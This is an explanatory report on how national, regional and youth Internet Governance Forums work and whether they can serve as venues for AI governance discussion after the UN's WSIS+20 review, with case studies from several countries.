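# National and Regional Internet Governance Forums as Places to Discuss AI Governance

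## What the national and regional forums are and how they work

National and regional internet governance forums are public meetings where officials, companies, civil society groups and technical experts from one country or region discuss policy for the internet and newer technologies such as artificial intelligence. They follow the model of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations meeting held every year since 2006. They are usually called NRIs (national and regional initiatives), a term that also covers sub-regional and youth forums. There are more than 180 NRIs, and neither they nor the IGF make law. They are relevant to AI because of their reach. During WSIS+20, the UN's 2025 review of its digital policy, participants proposed them as an existing network for inclusive discussion of AI. How useful they would be for this depends a good deal on who runs them and what happens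 to their conclusions.

### From a world summit to local forums

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Geneva phase left questions about internet governance unresolved. In the Tunis Agenda, the summit's closing document, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a new forum by the second quarter of 2006. They gave it a broad remit to discuss public policy on the internet, identify emerging issues and, where appropriate, make recommendations. The IGF has no oversight function, does not replace existing institutions and cannot make binding decisions. It ran on renewable mandates until 2025, when the UN General Assembly made it permanent.

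The forums are "multistakeholder", which means they are open to governments, the private sector, civil society and the technical community. There is disagreement about whether these groups have equal standing. The Tunis Agenda has them act "in their respective roles" and leaves authority over public policy with states, whereas everyone takes part in the IGF and the NRIs on an equal footing. The two ideas can coexist because the forums make no decisions. A campaigner can argue with a minister as an equal during a session, while the minister keeps the authority to decide policy.

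Markus Kummer describes the local forums as an unintended consequence in GISWatch's *The IGF and NRIs* (2017), part of a yearly review from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network. Kummer headed the IGF Secretariat, the small UN office that supports the IGF, from 2006 to 2010. Governments had encouraged national and regional multistakeholder processes in one paragraph of the Tunis Agenda, but their aim was to spread the internet for development, and they did not connect these processes to the IGF. By Kummer's account, a Caribbean forum met as early as 2005, with no link to the UN process. The United Kingdom held Europe's first national forum in 2007, led by the operator of the .uk domain. An East African forum and the European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG) followed in 2008.

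The East African case is the best documented of these. Developing countries had little presence in international debates on internet policy, and *A Step Towards Meaningful Participation* (Peake, 2009) describes a process meant to change this. People in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda began with online discussions, one per country, to find the issues that mattered most to them. Each country then held a national meeting, in October 2008 according to the invitation sent through KICTANet, a Kenyan policy network. The results went to a three-day regional forum in Nairobi in November, and from there to the global IGF in Hyderabad, India. *East Africa prepares for global Internet Governance Forum* (Wanjiku, 2008) reports that participants in Nairobi worried about expensive connections, missing infrastructure, cybersecurity, data protection and the management of country domain names.

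By April 2009 Burundi had asked to join, and Peake saw the first signs of an effect on policy, including progress on the rules for the Rwandan and Ugandan country domains. But Peake had helped organise the regional forum and does not explain what the meetings contributed to that progress.

The network has grown quickly since then. A Secretariat official put the number of forums at 50 or 60 in 2015 and over 160 in 2023, according to *NRIs Coordination Session*, a report by Digital Watch, which covers digital policy meetings. GISWatch's *Overview* (2017) reports close to a hundred for 2017. Digital Watch's *Multistakeholder digital governance beyond 2025* gives a figure of over 176 for June 2025, and an IGF brochure from spring 2026 gives over 180.

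These counts are not directly comparable because the 2017 estimate included forums that organised themselves without official recognition, while the later figures cover only forums that the Secretariat recognises. A recognised forum can also skip a year and stay on the list, as long as it still has an organising committee and its community still wants the forum. In the IGF's directory of youth forums, *Youth Initiatives*, more than half of the entries list the meeting date as "to be confirmed". The figure of 180 therefore counts recognised organisers, and the number of forums that meet in any one year is probably lower.

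The count has also been useful politically. Farzaneh Badiei, then at Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project, recalls in GISWatch's *NRIs and the United Nations IGF* (2017) that the Secretariat began listing the NRIs ahead of its 2010 meeting. The General Assembly was about to decide whether to renew the IGF's mandate, and the growing number of local forums was a good argument for renewal.

### Recognition, and the dispute over three groups or four

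At first the Secretariat passed on its expectations by word of mouth. In 2012, after pressure from civil society groups, it published minimum criteria for being listed on the IGF website. Badiei's GISWatch essay credits the criteria with getting one NRI to open its meetings, which had been closed. In 2016 the Secretariat and the existing forums expanded the criteria into a handbook, *IGF Initiatives*, which people in the network call the Toolkit.

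Under the Toolkit a forum has to satisfy five principles:

- **Open and transparent.** Anyone with an interest may take part, in the preparations as well as the meeting, and the organisers keep the wider community informed of their plans.
- **Inclusive.** The organisers consult the public on the programme before they settle it.
- **Bottom-up.** The agenda reflects what the community says it needs.
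- **Non-commercial.** Attendance is free. Sponsors may pay the costs, and usually do.
- **Multistakeholder.** The organising committee has members from at least three of the four groups (government, private sector, civil society, technical community), with the goal of including all four over time.

A new forum applies by sending the Secretariat its name, the names and affiliations of its committee members, a website, a contact person, details of the planned meeting and a statement that it will follow the principles. After the meeting it submits a full report, with the agenda, the main points of each session, the budget and attendance figures by stakeholder group and gender. The Secretariat reviews these documents and, if they meet the conditions, adds the forum to the IGF website. A group that has organised but not yet met can be listed there as "in formation". The Secretariat mostly just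 checks documents, and Badiei notes that it did not police the forums. Still, the listing matters. The researcher David Souter observes in GISWatch's *NRIs* (2017) that the Toolkit is advisory in name, but that a national forum would be hard to run without complying with it.

Coordinators of the forums have debated the three-group minimum in 2026, as part of the first review of the Toolkit since its adoption. At an online meeting on 28 May, they discussed whether to require all four groups, according to the IGF Secretariat's *National, (Sub)Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives Virtual Meeting V Summary Report* (2026). When they discussed it again on 29 June, several participants wanted to keep the minimum at three because some places cannot sustain the participation of every group, according to the Secretariat's *National, (Sub)Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives Virtual Meeting VI Summary Report*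 (2026). They reached no decision, and the Secretariat planned further consultations. Participants had suggested in May that the review could run until the global IGF in December.

With a minimum of three groups, a forum can win recognition with no civil society member on its committee, or with no government member, which gives it a weaker connection to policymakers. A minimum of four would prevent both, but it would let any one group block a forum by staying away. Such a block is plausible, since organisers who answered the survey behind GISWatch's overview described countries where a forum is virtually impossible to set up unless the government is heavily involved, and others where the government pays hardly any attention. Souter raises the case of Pakistan, where digital rights activists tried to start a forum in opposition to a bill that the government had proposed, but leaves open whether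 such a forum would have qualified.

Neither version of the rule would guarantee a range of opinion. Souter describes a cybersecurity panel at one NRI that fully met the multistakeholder requirement, yet all its members were white men over 50 who held the same view of the subject.

### National, regional and youth forums

A national forum covers one UN member state, and its participants can discuss a policy question while the government is still working on it. Some national committees use their meeting to prepare for the global IGF and borrow its themes, while others start with issues that are contentious in their own country. Souter has seen the British forum try both approaches and finds the second more interesting.

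A regional forum brings together countries in the same part of the world, or in some cases countries that share a language or culture. Participants compare national policies and look for common ground. Their styles vary widely. EuroDIG is free-flowing and attracts many internet professionals, while the other regional meetings Souter attended were often more formal, perhaps because intergovernmental agencies were more involved in them.

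A youth forum follows the same principles and recognition process as the national and regional forums, but young people set its agenda. Each youth forum sets its own age range (18 to 30 in Argentina). Some operate independently, and others, such as Ghana's, operate inside the national forum.

### One yearly cycle

The work starts with the organising committee, whose members are often volunteers. They plan the programme, logistics and finances, look for sponsors, and try to draw in groups that have not taken part before. The Toolkit lets each forum decide how many members the committee has and how long they serve.

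The committee then puts out a public call for issues, asking people through a website, a mailing list and social media what the meeting should be about. Some committees draft an agenda first and then invite changes to it. Either way, they sort the suggestions and settle the programme, ideally by consensus. This process determines whether AI gets onto the agenda, and it favours people who already follow the forum. Souter's GISWatch essay argues that the priorities of internet insiders, who make up most of the audience, often differ from those of people who merely use the internet and depend on it.

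Once the topics are fixed, the committee plans sessions on them and looks for speakers from different stakeholder groups. The meeting then takes place in person, online or both. Many forums appoint rapporteurs to write down the main points of each session.

After the meeting, the committee puts out a draft report for comment and then publishes the final version. The Toolkit recommends publishing it within twelve weeks of the meeting. Many reports include messages, which are short, non-binding conclusions. The Swiss forum issues consensus messages after every meeting, according to Digital Watch's *IGF 2024 NRIs Coordination Session*. Some forums only list the points each speaker made, so a reader can learn very little from their reports about what participants agreed on.

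Some conclusions then travel upwards. Kenya's are supposed to feed into the East African forum, then the African one, then the global IGF, as CIO Africa's *Kenya Internet Governance Forum marks 10th anniversary* (2017) describes the chain. The NRIs also appear at the global IGF as a group. For the 2026 meeting, which APC (2026) announces for 14 to 18 December in Nairobi, they have committed themselves to five sessions:

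- one main session on a theme that the whole network chooses;
- three collaborative sessions, in which several forums jointly take up a particular issue;
- one coordination session, where the forums discuss their own work and their cooperation.

The forums choose the topics much as they build their own programmes. At the June meeting they agreed to start with an online survey of priorities. The IGF Secretariat was to analyse the answers and bring the results back to the network for endorsement, and working groups would then prepare each session. Five sessions, out of 359 on the IGF (2026) schedule for Nairobi, leave little room for more than 180 forums to report. NRI members can also contribute to the working groups that run between the annual meetings.

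### What "distributed" means

The NRIs form a distributed network that no central body runs. Each forum answers first to its own community and chooses its own committee, topics and form of output. The Secretariat keeps the list of contacts, hosts regular online meetings, gives advice and provides web pages for forums that cannot afford their own. It cannot tell a forum what to discuss or conclude, though it can decline to list a forum or remove one that stops reporting.

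This separation was deliberate. The advisory group that plans the global IGF wanted to make clear that the local forums were not official UN activities, which is why, according to Badiei, they are called "initiatives". The UN connection still helps them. In a GISWatch essay, Kummer recalls a member of the technical community saying at the first West African forum, in 2009, "This is the first time the Minister is talking to us." Kummer believes the minister came because of the forum's link to the UN, however weak.

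No rule requires a government, a company or the IGF itself to act on a forum's message, or even to reply to it. A forum's influence comes through its participants, when an official or a member of parliament uses an argument from the forum in their own work. Nobody can direct all the forums to take up the same question about AI in the same year.

In practice, the forums' agendas still converge. The GISWatch overview, based on written answers from 27 forums, found that topics were much alike across the world in 2017 and that AI was already among the fashionable ones. It warned that forums, especially newer ones, might be passing global themes down to local communities instead of finding out what those communities needed, as they were supposed to. A national forum's session on AI may therefore owe more to that year's international agenda than to what people in the country asked for.

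## What the WSIS+20 documents say about the forums and AI

In the resolution that closed WSIS+20 in December 2025, governments praised the national and regional forums and set out UN work on AI, but they did not connect the two. Most of the papers that do connect them are by people who work in the IGF and the NRIs. Their case for using the forums to discuss AI is plausible, but it depends on claims about what the forums achieve, and the review documents contain little evidence for those claims.

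### The outcome document

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution A/RES/80/173, has separate sections on AI and internet governance, and the forums appear in the internet governance section. In paragraph 97, governments welcome "more than 170" national, regional and youth forums and credit them with improving multistakeholder discussion in a majority of member states. Paragraph 99 makes the IGF permanent. In paragraph 102, governments call on the IGF to support national and regional initiatives, and in paragraph 103 they ask for a stronger Secretariat, partly for that purpose.

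This is more recognition than the NRIs had before, but the duties fall on the IGF and its Secretariat. These paragraphs contain no request for governments or regulators to consult their national forums. In paragraph 100, governments ask UN bodies to take into account the outcomes of the IGF's annual meetings and of its "intersessional" work, which IGF groups do between meetings. Elsewhere they list the NRIs separately from intersessional work, so a local forum's messages would probably need to pass through the global IGF before any UN body had a reason to consider them.

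The AI section covers paragraphs 84 to 87. Governments first note the approach they took in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. In paragraph 86 they ask a UN inter-agency group to map the UN's own AI training and research programmes and fill the gaps, for example with a fellowship for government officials. Paragraph 87 concerns two new UN processes: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other stakeholders discuss policy.

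Two phrases could arguably cover the NRIs, but neither gives them a part in discussing how AI should be governed, which is the role their supporters have in mind. In paragraph 85, governments promise to use "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" to build AI capacity in developing countries, through training, computing power and access to AI applications. In paragraph 87, they describe the Scientific Panel as drawing on existing "national, regional and international initiatives and research networks" for evidence to use in its scientific assessments.

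### From the Zero Draft to the final text

The earlier drafts contain no link between the NRIs and AI either. The United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025), the first full text of the negotiations, assigned AI capacity-building to UN agencies working within their existing resources. The first revision, dated 7 November, extended the task to international organisations more generally. The second revision (United Nations, 2025), dated 3 December, added the phrase "multi-stakeholder mechanisms" two weeks before the vote.

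| Text | Who should support AI capacity-building | Forums welcomed | Request on IGF funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft | UN agencies and bodies | More than 170 national and regional forums | Proposals on future funding, no deadline |
| First revision, 7 November | UN bodies and other international organisations | Adds youth forums to the description | Same |
| Second revision, 3 December | UN and "multi-stakeholder mechanisms" | Same | A proposal during the 80th session, mixing core UN money and voluntary contributions |
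| Outcome document, 17 December | Same | Same | A proposal during the 80th session, with no mention of the mix |

The AI section also became narrower. The Zero Draft acknowledged concerns about AI's effects on employment, the environment, human rights and the reliability of information. That sentence was gone by November, and the final AI section has no equivalent. A national forum could plausibly contribute local experience on these subjects, probably more than on high-performance computing.

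The drafts give no reasons for these changes, but there was pressure to shorten the text. *Internet Governance*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, attributes most of the requests for deletions to the United States, which would have preferred the UN to stay out of digital policy altogether.

### Who made the link

The IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI, 2025) made the clearest proposal. The PNAI is a working group, active since 2023, that writes recommendations on AI policy between annual IGF meetings. In September 2025, its facilitators responded to the Zero Draft with a two-page submission offering the network as a "hub" for AI research and training. They argued that one of the network's advantages was its access to the NRIs in every region, and that connections to local actors would help with research and mapping and make training more inclusive.

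The submission also calls PNAI an existing "multistakeholder mechanism on AI", and very similar words appeared in the negotiating text less than three months later. PNAI may have influenced the drafters, but the phrase is common in UN documents and the drafts do not credit anyone. PNAI could only invite the forums to help, and in their offer the facilitators do not explain how many forums had agreed to take part, what they would do or who would pay them.

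The NRIs had made their case two months earlier, in the National, Regional, Sub-Regional, and Youth IGF Initiatives' *Position on WSIS+20 and Internet governance beyond 2025* (2025), which 177 forums developed and endorsed through several rounds of consultation. They mainly asked that regulators and national parliaments hear from the multistakeholder community before making final decisions, and said the NRIs could be a "natural sounding board" for this. They also wanted the IGF to produce non-binding recommendations that governments would consider, and they offered to help carry out the results of WSIS+20.

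The position refers several times to "emerging technologies" but does not mention AI by name. It asks governments to clarify that internet governance and digital governance are the same thing, which would have put AI within the forums' remit. Governments instead reaffirmed the 2005 definition of internet governance, which is about the evolution and use of the internet, and kept AI in a separate section.

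### Four claims that evidence can test

Nobody sets out the full case for the network in one place. PNAI's submission, the NRIs' position and later papers by their supporters together rest on four claims:

1. The forums reach people whom global meetings miss. Attendance records can test this, provided they show who came and whether the same people already take part in global debates.
2. The agenda comes from those people. The test is to compare what the public asked for with what the organisers put on the programme.
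3. Their views travel upward. This requires a traceable path from a local session to a text or discussion at the global IGF or elsewhere in the UN.
4. Decision-makers use the results. The best evidence would be a law, strategy or negotiating position that changed because of a forum. An official who credits the forum would be weaker evidence, but still useful.

A forum can be worthwhile even if not all of the claims hold. A national forum could help its own parliament write an AI law even if nobody at the UN read its messages. But the UN could rely on the network for local views on AI only if the first three claims held, and the fourth would determine whether collecting those views made any difference.

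Organisers have doubts about some of them. EuroDIG's *Implementing WSIS+20 Review Outcomes through Collaboration amongst European National and Regional Initiatives* (2026) records a workshop held in Brussels on 27 May 2026 and includes a machine-made transcript. Matthias Kettemann of the Austrian forum described a small survey in which the organisers asked random people about internet governance, and nobody knew what the organisers were talking about. Declan McDermott said that the Irish forum's first public call for topics brought in two or three submissions, so he approached particular groups directly, including an industry association. That may be sensible for a new forum, but it makes the agenda depend on which groups the organiser thinks to contact.

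On the third claim, the most useful critique comes from two supporters of the network. Concettina Cassa works for Italy's digital agency and is active in the Italian forum, and Anriette Esterhuysen advises APC on internet governance. In *Beyond permanence*, a paper that grew out of an IGF webinar in April, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) call the NRIs the IGF's "distributed infrastructure", but find limited feedback between the local and global levels and few mechanisms for getting the forums' conclusions into policy processes. They also criticise how the global IGF writes its messages, which they describe as an overnight selection of extracts from what workshop organisers submit. If that description is accurate, a point that a national forum spent months developing could easily be left out of the messages.

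There is some evidence for the fourth claim, though not on AI. At the Brussels workshop, Jordan Carter of Nominet, the company that runs the .uk domain, said colleagues believed that several years of discussion at the UK forum had shaped how the Online Safety Act was put into practice. He also described how the Australian forum's committee circulated a draft position on WSIS+20 a month before its 2024 meeting, debated it there and treated the absence of objections as consensus. The Australian government later published a paper with somewhat similar views, but Carter could not tell whether the forum had influenced the paper or the two had agreed from the start. Most attempts to measure the forums' influence will have this problem, because officials often attend and help to shape the conclusions.

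### What should the forums produce?

Supporters of the IGF disagree about whether it and the NRIs should do more than host discussions. The best map of the disagreement is Global Partners Digital's *Stakeholder Positions on IGF in WSIS+20* (2025), which compares eleven positions published by June 2025. Global Partners Digital is a human rights organisation, and its own position is among the eleven. All of them supported a permanent, multistakeholder IGF. They differed over its outputs:

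- The European Union, the IGF's Leadership Panel and Global Partners Digital wanted clearer outputs. Australia went further and proposed using the NRIs as channels for implementing what the UN agrees.
- ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, APNIC, the registry for internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, and the Internet Society warned against a drift into setting policy.
- The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, wanted to rebuild the mandate around digital justice, with equity and rights at the centre.

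Officials can speak fairly freely at the IGF because it is non-binding. If a meeting's text began to influence policy, officials would have reason to arrive with instructions and argue over wording. But a minister drafting an AI law has little use for a report that only lists what each speaker said. Global Partners Digital noted that few of those calling for clearer outputs had explained how to reconcile them with an open discussion.

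Forums can produce useful outputs without negotiating them. A participant in Brussels described the Dutch forum's argument maps, which set out the arguments for and against a contested policy, such as restricting encryption. People with opposing views build each map together, usually over three sessions, and each person must supply points on both sides. The maps do not weight the arguments or include a recommendation. Cassa and Esterhuysen propose short policy briefs on one or two topics a year, which would draw on the NRIs' work without needing to claim consensus. This approach seems to suit AI better than consensus messages, since people disagree about the basic questions and a text that everybody accepts is likely to be vague.

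Speakers at the EuroDIG workshop disagreed about whether the forums should implement WSIS goals. Carter said that none of the forums he had worked with saw itself as an agency for implementing WSIS, and that carrying out the UN's list of goals would turn a bottom-up process into a top-down one. McDermott largely agreed. Kettemann saw no contradiction, and thought that a forum could translate the UN's goals into national priorities. Even so, the workshop's adopted messages, which Carvell, Khan and Lukáš (2026) compiled, describe the NRIs as "effective multistakeholder fora for implementing WSIS+20 goals". Consensus messages can leave out the most informative part of a discussion, and these do not mention that two of the panel had objected to roughly that description.

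Cassa's proposal for "NRI labs" is an attempt at a compromise. The labs would be voluntary spaces where several forums compare experience on a practical problem. In a lab on trustworthy AI in public administration, for example, participants could exchange methods for buying AI systems, managing their risks and keeping humans in charge of them. The labs would make no shared policy and issue no binding recommendations, which would suit the forums' limited powers. This is the most specific proposal in these papers for the forums' work on AI. But exchanging procurement methods would mostly benefit officials and specialists, and would do less for the people the network is supposed to reach.

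The Global Digital Justice Forum's objection is more fundamental, because better outputs would not answer it. An equal right to speak does not give a local campaign group the resources of a large technology company. Cassa and Esterhuysen share part of this concern, warning that multistakeholder processes can legitimise existing arrangements and that the growing alignment between big technology companies and their home governments makes the imbalance harder to deal with. McDermott advised making sure that no one sector dominates a session on AI, since a panel with only OpenAI or Anthropic would be one-sided. A balanced panel would help the discussion but would not change who owns the models and the computing power. The justice coalition had offered no specific plan for the IGF's structure when Global Partners Digital made its comparison.

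People also disagree about whether internet governance forums are the right place to discuss AI at all. In *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), published by the .de domain operator DENIC, the internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter describes two camps. People from the internet community tend to argue that AI depends on the internet and that principles such as openness and bottom-up policymaking apply to it too. Many in business and computer science see AI as a new problem, because domain names and internet addresses need global coordination, while data and algorithms are not suited to it. The second camp has a point about technical coordination, but the NRIs do not coordinate anything technical. Their case for a role in AI is that they can bring local people into a policy discussion, which they can do whether or not AI resembles the internet.

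### What has happened since the resolution

The NRIs discussed the resolution at an online meeting on 19 January 2026. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *National, (Sub)Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives Virtual Meeting I Summary Report* (2026), participants wanted the Secretariat to make the NRIs better known across the UN, perhaps with an official letter citing the resolution. The Iraqi forum had already invited the UN Development Programme to join its organising committee. Participants also proposed a small working group on implementation and a "Project Lab" session where forums would design joint projects. They suggested that forums meet before the global IGF where possible so that their views could inform it. The summary does not mention AI.

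Elsewhere in the IGF, AI has become more prominent. According to DENIC, an expert group that met in New York in April produced 68 recommendations, including stronger NRIs and closer coordination with the Global Dialogue. CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026) reports that in June the IGF's advisory group approved AI as the subject of one of the four networks. EuroDIG proposed that the advisory group and the UN's Scientific Panel exchange non-voting liaisons, but the advisory group postponed the discussion. In mid-2026, Kleinwächter saw few links between the two communities and counted only one person with an internet governance background among the panel's 40 members, its co-chair Maria Ressa.

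The lab idea now has a competitor. Kleinwächter reports in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) that the EU introduced "Internet Governance Labs" for the Nairobi meeting, to examine how new technologies might affect the internet. Critics found it unclear how the labs would differ from the IGF's existing working groups.

The IGF's funding remains unsettled. In the resolution, governments invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for the IGF during the General Assembly's 80th session. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which works on cross-border legal problems online, had suggested waiting until the 81st session so that the proposal could follow a review of the IGF's organisation, but governments kept the earlier date. The 80th session ended in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Secretary-General had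 submitted a proposal by then. There was little room for generous funding, since he had proposed cutting the UN's 2026 budget by $577 million, or 15 per cent, and removing 2,681 posts, according to the United Nations.

Supporters disagree about where the money should come from. At the April webinar, a British official defended voluntary contributions as part of the IGF's past success, while the Internet Society's speaker wanted more predictable funding. The request covers funding for the IGF, and the resolution does not promise the NRIs any money of their own, though a better-funded Secretariat could give them more help.

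The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. CADE's account of the official summary does not mention the NRIs, and there is no sign that the organisers gave them a formal part, although people from the forums may have attended in other roles.

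National and regional forums could have fitted into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the organisers invited stakeholders as well as governments to offer to co-chair its thematic discussions. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) includes a session on existing AI governance initiatives and a plenary called "Dialogue of Dialogues", about how the various processes might complement one another. Two civil society organisations, CCG and GNI (2026), had asked in May for coordination with the IGF and several other bodies. The next Dialogue is due to take place in New York in May 2027. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, rejects the process, so even a formal role at the Dialogue would not bring the forums' views before the US government.

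## What individual forums have done on AI

The forums have no formal role in the UN's new AI processes, so any influence they have on AI policy probably comes through their own governments. Some organisers say they have had such influence. The forums' records are good evidence that people discussed AI, and usually of who spoke. But a claim of influence depends on what the government would have done if the forum had never met, which the records cannot show. Mauritius is the clearest example of this problem.

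### Mauritius

The Mauritian forum chose AI as the theme of its meeting in early April 2025. That June, its organiser, Mahindranath Basgupul, told a session for NRI coordinators in Norway that the government had decided after the meeting "to go forward with AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #271 NRIs Coordination Session* (2025). A machine-made summary on the same page presents this as an example of how government engagement can lead to "policy adoption". That overstates what Basgupul said, because he did not name a policy that the government had adopted or explain how the forum had affected its decision.

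The government acted on AI over the following year. Its June 2025 budget included an AI unit in the technology ministry, 25 million rupees to equip ministries with AI tools, and tax deductions for small companies that invest in AI. On 9 April 2026, almost exactly a year after the forum, the government launched a national AI strategy and accompanying ethical guidelines. The strategy covers six areas, from digital infrastructure to international collaboration. Under the strategy, a digital assistant called DIVA would become the default way for citizens to use the government's mobile services.

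Officials do not mention the forum when they explain where these measures came from. *Budget Measures 2025/26* (2025), by the country's economic development agency, EDB Mauritius, presents the AI measures as a continuation of the Government Programme 2025-2029. The Government of Mauritius' *National AI Strategy 2025-2030* bases the strategy on the same programme and a digital blueprint. It describes consultations through the ministry's own five working groups, on subjects such as ethics and automation in government. The head of Business Mauritius, a business association, chaired the core team. The UN Development Programme also ran consultations, and UNDP (2026) lists groups including telecoms operators, start-ups, universities and the health and financial sectors, but not the forum.

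The Mauritian government was interested in AI before the forum. Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes an earlier national strategy that came out of a month of work by a group under the Secretary to the Cabinet.

The forum could still have had an influence. People from the forum may have joined the working groups, which included academics and civil society, and a public meeting on AI may have made it easier for ministers to fund it. Another possible link is President Dharambeer Gokhool, who spoke at the global IGF in June 2025 and later wrote the opening foreword to the strategy. In its summary report of the global meeting, the IGF (2025) quotes him as wanting "a human touch" alongside high technology, and in the foreword he writes that AI should strengthen human judgement, not replace it. But many leaders talk about AI this way, whether or not they have been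 to a forum.

The case is more informative about how governments consult people on AI. Mauritius wanted a multistakeholder consultation and already had a forum built for that purpose, but it relied on its own working groups and UNDP's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI. The forum might have helped most with involving civil society. UNDP's March 2026 list names no civil society groups, although its account of the launch a month later includes civil society among those consulted (UNDP, 2026). If other countries are similar, the forums will have to persuade governments and other parts of the UN that they are worth using.

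### Forums in other regions

Adriana Castro, a professor and member of the Colombian forum, also credited its four working groups in June 2025 with contributing to policies on AI and child protection, according to a machine-generated summary by Digital Watch. The summary does not name the policies, and given what happened with the Mauritian summary, it is best treated as a lead to check. The claim is still plausible, because the government takes part in the forum's frequent meetings, which give it many more chances to comment on a draft policy than a forum that meets once a year. The forum's coordinator, Julián Casasbuenas, told the session in Norway that it tried to meet every month and was about to reach its hundredth meeting.

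From the outset, the Caribbean forum's organisers recorded what participants agreed on in a Caribbean Internet Governance Policy Framework, which reached its fourth edition in 2024. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body, helps to run the forum and can present the results to ministries. Nigel Cassimire, who works for the union, admitted in Norway that the evidence of impact was anecdotal and said the forum was setting up ways to measure it. He was talking about digital policy in general, not AI. But a standing document would also work well for AI policy, since anyone could compare successive editions with the laws that followed.

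Participants in the Asia-Pacific regional forum produce a synthesis document with calls to action. The forum's conference report, APrIGF (2025), also covers a parliamentary track, where other participants can speak directly to legislators. The calls to action show only what participants wanted, and someone would have to track the MPs' later work to find out whether they used them.

West African MPs issued their own declaration on internet governance in 2025. Mary Uduma, who coordinates the West African forum, said one aim of involving MPs was to win votes for renewing the IGF's mandate, but she did not mention AI.

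The Japanese forum shows that AI does not now dominate every agenda. Masanobu Kato, its representative in Norway, recalled that some newspapers had described the 2023 global IGF in Kyoto as a meeting about AI governance. Public interest in the IGF then faded. When Kato described the Japanese forum's meeting of May 2025, he picked out the local issue of online gambling, which is generally illegal in Japan but available through foreign websites. A bottom-up agenda should sometimes favor local concerns over AI, even if that is inconvenient for anyone who wants 180 forums to discuss AI.

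Other organisers bring up AI before participants do. In its call for input for 2026, the forum for the Mano River Union, which covers Liberia, Sierra Leone, Guinea and Côte d'Ivoire, asks for "emerging issues" and gives AI, platform governance and cybersecurity as examples. The call also drew on the previous year's report and on consultations in the four countries, so the examples may reflect what people there had already raised (MRU IGF, 2026). But if many replies mention AI, it will be hard to tell how many do so because the call suggested it.

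Italy's forum is closer to its government than most. Its committee sits inside the government's Department for Digital Transformation, and the first day of its October 2025 meeting in Rome focused on AI and the balance between regulation and innovation, according to IGF Italy. Officials already take part in the forum, so they do not need a message from it.

### Following one concern: deepfakes

The best recent record of forums' work on AI starts with the IGF's youth track, a year-round programme that Youth IGF coordinators design with the Secretariat. It consists of a Global Youth Summit at the annual IGF and four workshops attached to regional forums. Participants chose AI governance as the theme for 2026, and each region picks its own issue within it.

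The European organisers, who included people from youth and national forums in Spain, Czechia, Italy, Switzerland and Germany, chose deepfakes and "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. On its programme page, the IGF (2026) describes an open mailing list and monthly planning meetings, and lists six meeting dates between January and May. It does not explain who proposed deepfakes or what the alternatives were. The process was more open than a committee choosing alone, but it mostly involved people who already organise youth forums.

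The workshop took place at the European regional forum in Brussels on 26 May, with 70 participants. EuroDIG's *From Deepfakes to “Nudification”* (2026) lists among the key participants Robbert Hoving, head of the Dutch online safety organisation Offlimits, and Federica Onori, an Italian MP and the special representative on AI of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from Europe, Central Asia and North America. A member of the Asia-Pacific youth forum moderated.

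In response to community feedback, the Secretariat introduced a new format for workshop reports to make the results more accessible and engaging and increase their impact. Results from each workshop are meant to inform the next one and then the summit in Nairobi, where participants will produce Messages from Youth. As of early December 2026, the summit had not yet taken place, so the concern had not completed its move from a regional forum to the global one.

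Onori, an MP, took part in the workshop, and the Secretariat arranged a separate exchange between Onori and the Italian youth forum. The Secretariat also began discussing further cooperation with the OSCE assembly. The IGF's mid-2026 update does not report any bill, amendment or recommendation resulting from these contacts (IGF, 2026).

Even if one appears later, the workshop may not deserve the credit, because politicians are hearing about deepfakes from many sources. allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026) reports that the Mauritian MP Manoj Seeburn questioned the technology minister about safeguards against deepfakes, disinformation and identity theft, with no sign that a forum prompted the question. A draft that changed after the workshop to match a specific proposal from its participants would be better evidence.

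The organisers of the 2025 European forum, held in Strasbourg in May, presented the results of the meeting, in which AI was prominent, at the global IGF in Norway the following month, according to Digital Watch's *EuroDIG outcomes shared at IGF 2025 session in Norway* (2025). But the official messages from Norway record views that participants expressed at the meeting there, as the IGF (2025) explains. If a global message matches a European one, then somebody raised the point in Norway, but it did not necessarily come from Strasbourg.

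The African workshop was scheduled for November 2026 in Accra, at the African Youth IGF. The programme page lists no sub-theme or results for it, so it cannot yet be compared with the European one.

### Which AI subjects come up

Young people at the European forum in 2026 had one of the broader lists of concerns. CADE's *YouthDig participants urge stronger youth role in shaping digital policy* (2026) reports that they asked for stronger protections around AI, surveillance, children's rights, accessibility and labour conditions. Across the cases, the subjects compare as follows:

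| Subject | Where it came up |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes and disinformation | European youth workshop and youth forum |
| Children | European youth forum; Colombian working groups, on child protection in general |
| Jobs and working conditions | European youth forum; a high-level session at the 2025 global IGF |
| Regulation and innovation | Italian forum; European regional forum |
| Public services | Mauritian government strategy, but not clearly the forum |
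| Data | An opening speech at the 2025 global IGF, on sharing the value of data with the people who produce it |
| Language | NRI sessions in Norway, as a barrier to taking part and not as a problem with AI |
| Risks specific to the most advanced models | Not among the subjects listed |

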